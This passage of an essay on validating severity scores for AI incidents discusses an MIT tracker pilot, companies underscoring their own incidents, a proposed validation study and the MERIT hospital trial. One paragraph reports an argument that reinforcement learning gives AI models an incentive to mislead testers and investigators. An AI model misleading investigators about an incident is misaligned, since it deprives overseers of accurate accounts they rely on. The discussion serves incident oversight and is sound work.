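The MIT tracker's pilot study comes closest, but it covered only ten incidents and had no outcome. It also shows how easily building and testing get mixed up. The models rated each incident's harm severity and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. On risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the human consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. They then tested the new instructions on the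 same ten incidents, and Opus 4.6 reached the human standard. The researchers say they will hold back other incidents to confirm the result. They didn't change the instructions for harm severity, so those figures aren't affected.

Mylius had earlier estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of the tracker's ratings differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale. Some wider gaps came from sparse or inconsistent reports.

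A better test is already possible for self-driving cars. Abraham and colleagues suggest checking severity ratings against the crash reports that US regulators collect and the serious-incident reports that the EU will require. Crash reports record injuries even when the press doesn't cover the crash, and the people who file them aren't trying to match a severity scale.

### When the company fills in the items

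The company that answers the four questions is often the one the answers reflect badly on. The break-in scores 6 under the fitted weights. Item C is disputable, so OpenAI could answer no to it without lying, which would lower the score to 3, below the cut-off.

Germany allocates donor livers largely by the MELD score, a weighted sum based on blood tests that predicts how soon a patient will die without a transplant. From 2012, inspectors found that doctors at several hospitals had reported false data, such as dialysis that never took place, to raise their patients' scores and move them up the waiting list. A company under scrutiny for an AI incident would usually want to lower the score instead.

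The evidence for security scores is mostly anecdotal. One CVSS user, for example, admitted picking an answer to force a low score. Company disclosures provide a more systematic example. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that companies that warned investors about cyberattacks were more likely to suffer one later. After US regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include the warning whatever their exposure, the link weakened without any company having to cheat.

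Companies may also not report incidents at all, and Matias and Zhang argue that New York's new AI law gives some of them a reason not to. They add that reinforcement learning gives AI models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, the model involved in an incident shouldn't supply the answers either.

An auditor can check for deliberate underscoring by having an outsider score a random sample of the same first reports and comparing the answers item by item. If the company says no to item C much more often than the outsider does, and rarely errs in the other direction, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. This check is better than looking for a suspicious number of totals just below the cut-off, because honest scoring can also produce a cluster there. With these weights, about 178 of every 1,000 honest staff reports score exactly 3 and only 36 score 4, because few combinations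 of answers add up to 4.

### A validation study for the example score

Suppose the company receives 1,000 staff reports a month and wants to know whether its fitted score works. It could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the wording of the items, the weights, the cut-off of 4 and the risk stated for each total. Register the document, with the pass marks, before collecting any data. If a language model does the scoring, include its version and instructions.
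2. Save every first report for three months, about 3,000 in all, and merge those about the same event.
3. Have raters score each incident from the first report alone. If an unknown answer could take the total to the cut-off, the incident counts as escalated.
4. Ask experienced staff who haven't seen the scores to decide, from the same report, whether they would review the incident that day.
5. Draw a random sample from each side of the cut-off, for example 300 of the roughly 375 incidents with 4 or more points and 600 of the other 2,625.
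6. Investigate all 900 fully. Give the files to the panel in random order, without the scores, the staff's decisions or any record of how the company responded.
7. Weight the results, so that each low-scoring incident in the sample stands for 4.4 incidents and each high-scoring one for 1.25.

Gerry and colleagues advise at least 100 cases with the outcome, and preferably more than 200. If the stated risks are right, the 900 investigations would find about 114 emergencies, 72 above the cut-off and 42 below it. A simple random sample would need about 1,250 investigations to find as many. The estimated share of emergencies caught would be about 33%, with a 95% interval from 25% to 41%. If each investigation took a tenth of the effort that METR put into the break-in, the work would take one person about seven years, or 14 people six months.

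The next table shows what each rule would achieve per 1,000 staff reports if the stated risks were exactly right and a missed emergency were seven times as bad as a false alarm. On yes/no items, the highest-category rule means escalating any report with at least one yes. The counts are rounded.

| Rule | Escalated | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, 4 or more | 125 | 30 | 95 | 16.4 |
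| Equal weights, 2 or more | 217 | 41 | 176 | 15.4 |
| Highest category | 667 | 78 | 590 | −6.4 |
| Unaided judgement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is the main reason to run the study. If experienced staff can achieve a net benefit of 20 by reading the reports, the company doesn't need the score.

The study is unlikely to settle whether fitted weights beat equal ones. The two rules disagree on only two kinds of incident. Only equal weights escalate incidents with just items A and B, about 95 in every 1,000 reports, and only fitted weights escalate incidents with just item D, about three in every 1,000. The sample would contain about 65 incidents with just A and B, of which perhaps eight would be emergencies. The 95% interval for the risk that such an incident is an emergency would run from about 5% to 23%, which includes the 12.5% at which escalation becomes worthwhile.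 A gate for injuries would handle the incidents with just item D.

A score might reasonably pass if it has a higher net benefit than unaided judgement and the number of emergencies is within 30% of the number it predicted. The company should also check in advance that its score could pass. For example, a manager who wants to catch at least half of all emergencies can reject this score without investigating anything, because it would catch only a third even if every stated risk were correct.

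### Whether the score improves decisions

A score can pass all these tests and still make no difference to the harm incidents cause. Staff may ignore it, or they may already deal first with the incidents it ranks highest. The team may have no time for the extra reviews, or a same-day review may come too late to limit the damage. Gerry and colleagues note that recent reviews have found little evidence that early warning scores benefit patients, and suggest that poor methods may partly explain this.

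The MERIT trial, published in 2005, shows how this can happen. Researchers randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to carry on as before or to introduce an emergency team that staff were to call when a patient met set warning criteria. Calls for emergency help nearly tripled. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial used single warning signs rather than a total score, but a score would depend just as much on people acting on it.

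To run a similar trial for AI incidents, a company could calculate the total for every report but show it to the team only in some weeks, chosen at random. Randomising individual reports would be simpler but would make the score look more useful than it is. The team has limited time, so a high total on one report would push others down the queue, including those whose totals were hidden.

The trial should measure what the score is supposed to improve, such as whether the team contains an emergency within 24 hours. Suppose the team now does so for 50% of emergencies and hopes to reach 65%. Even if reports could be randomised individually, the trial would need about 340 emergencies, or 3,700 staff reports, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Randomising by week would require more. Somebody would also have to investigate every report to find the emergencies that the team missed.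 It would be easier to measure whether each incident caused further harm within 30 days, because the company could check this for every report without convening a panel, although it would still miss harm that nobody reported.
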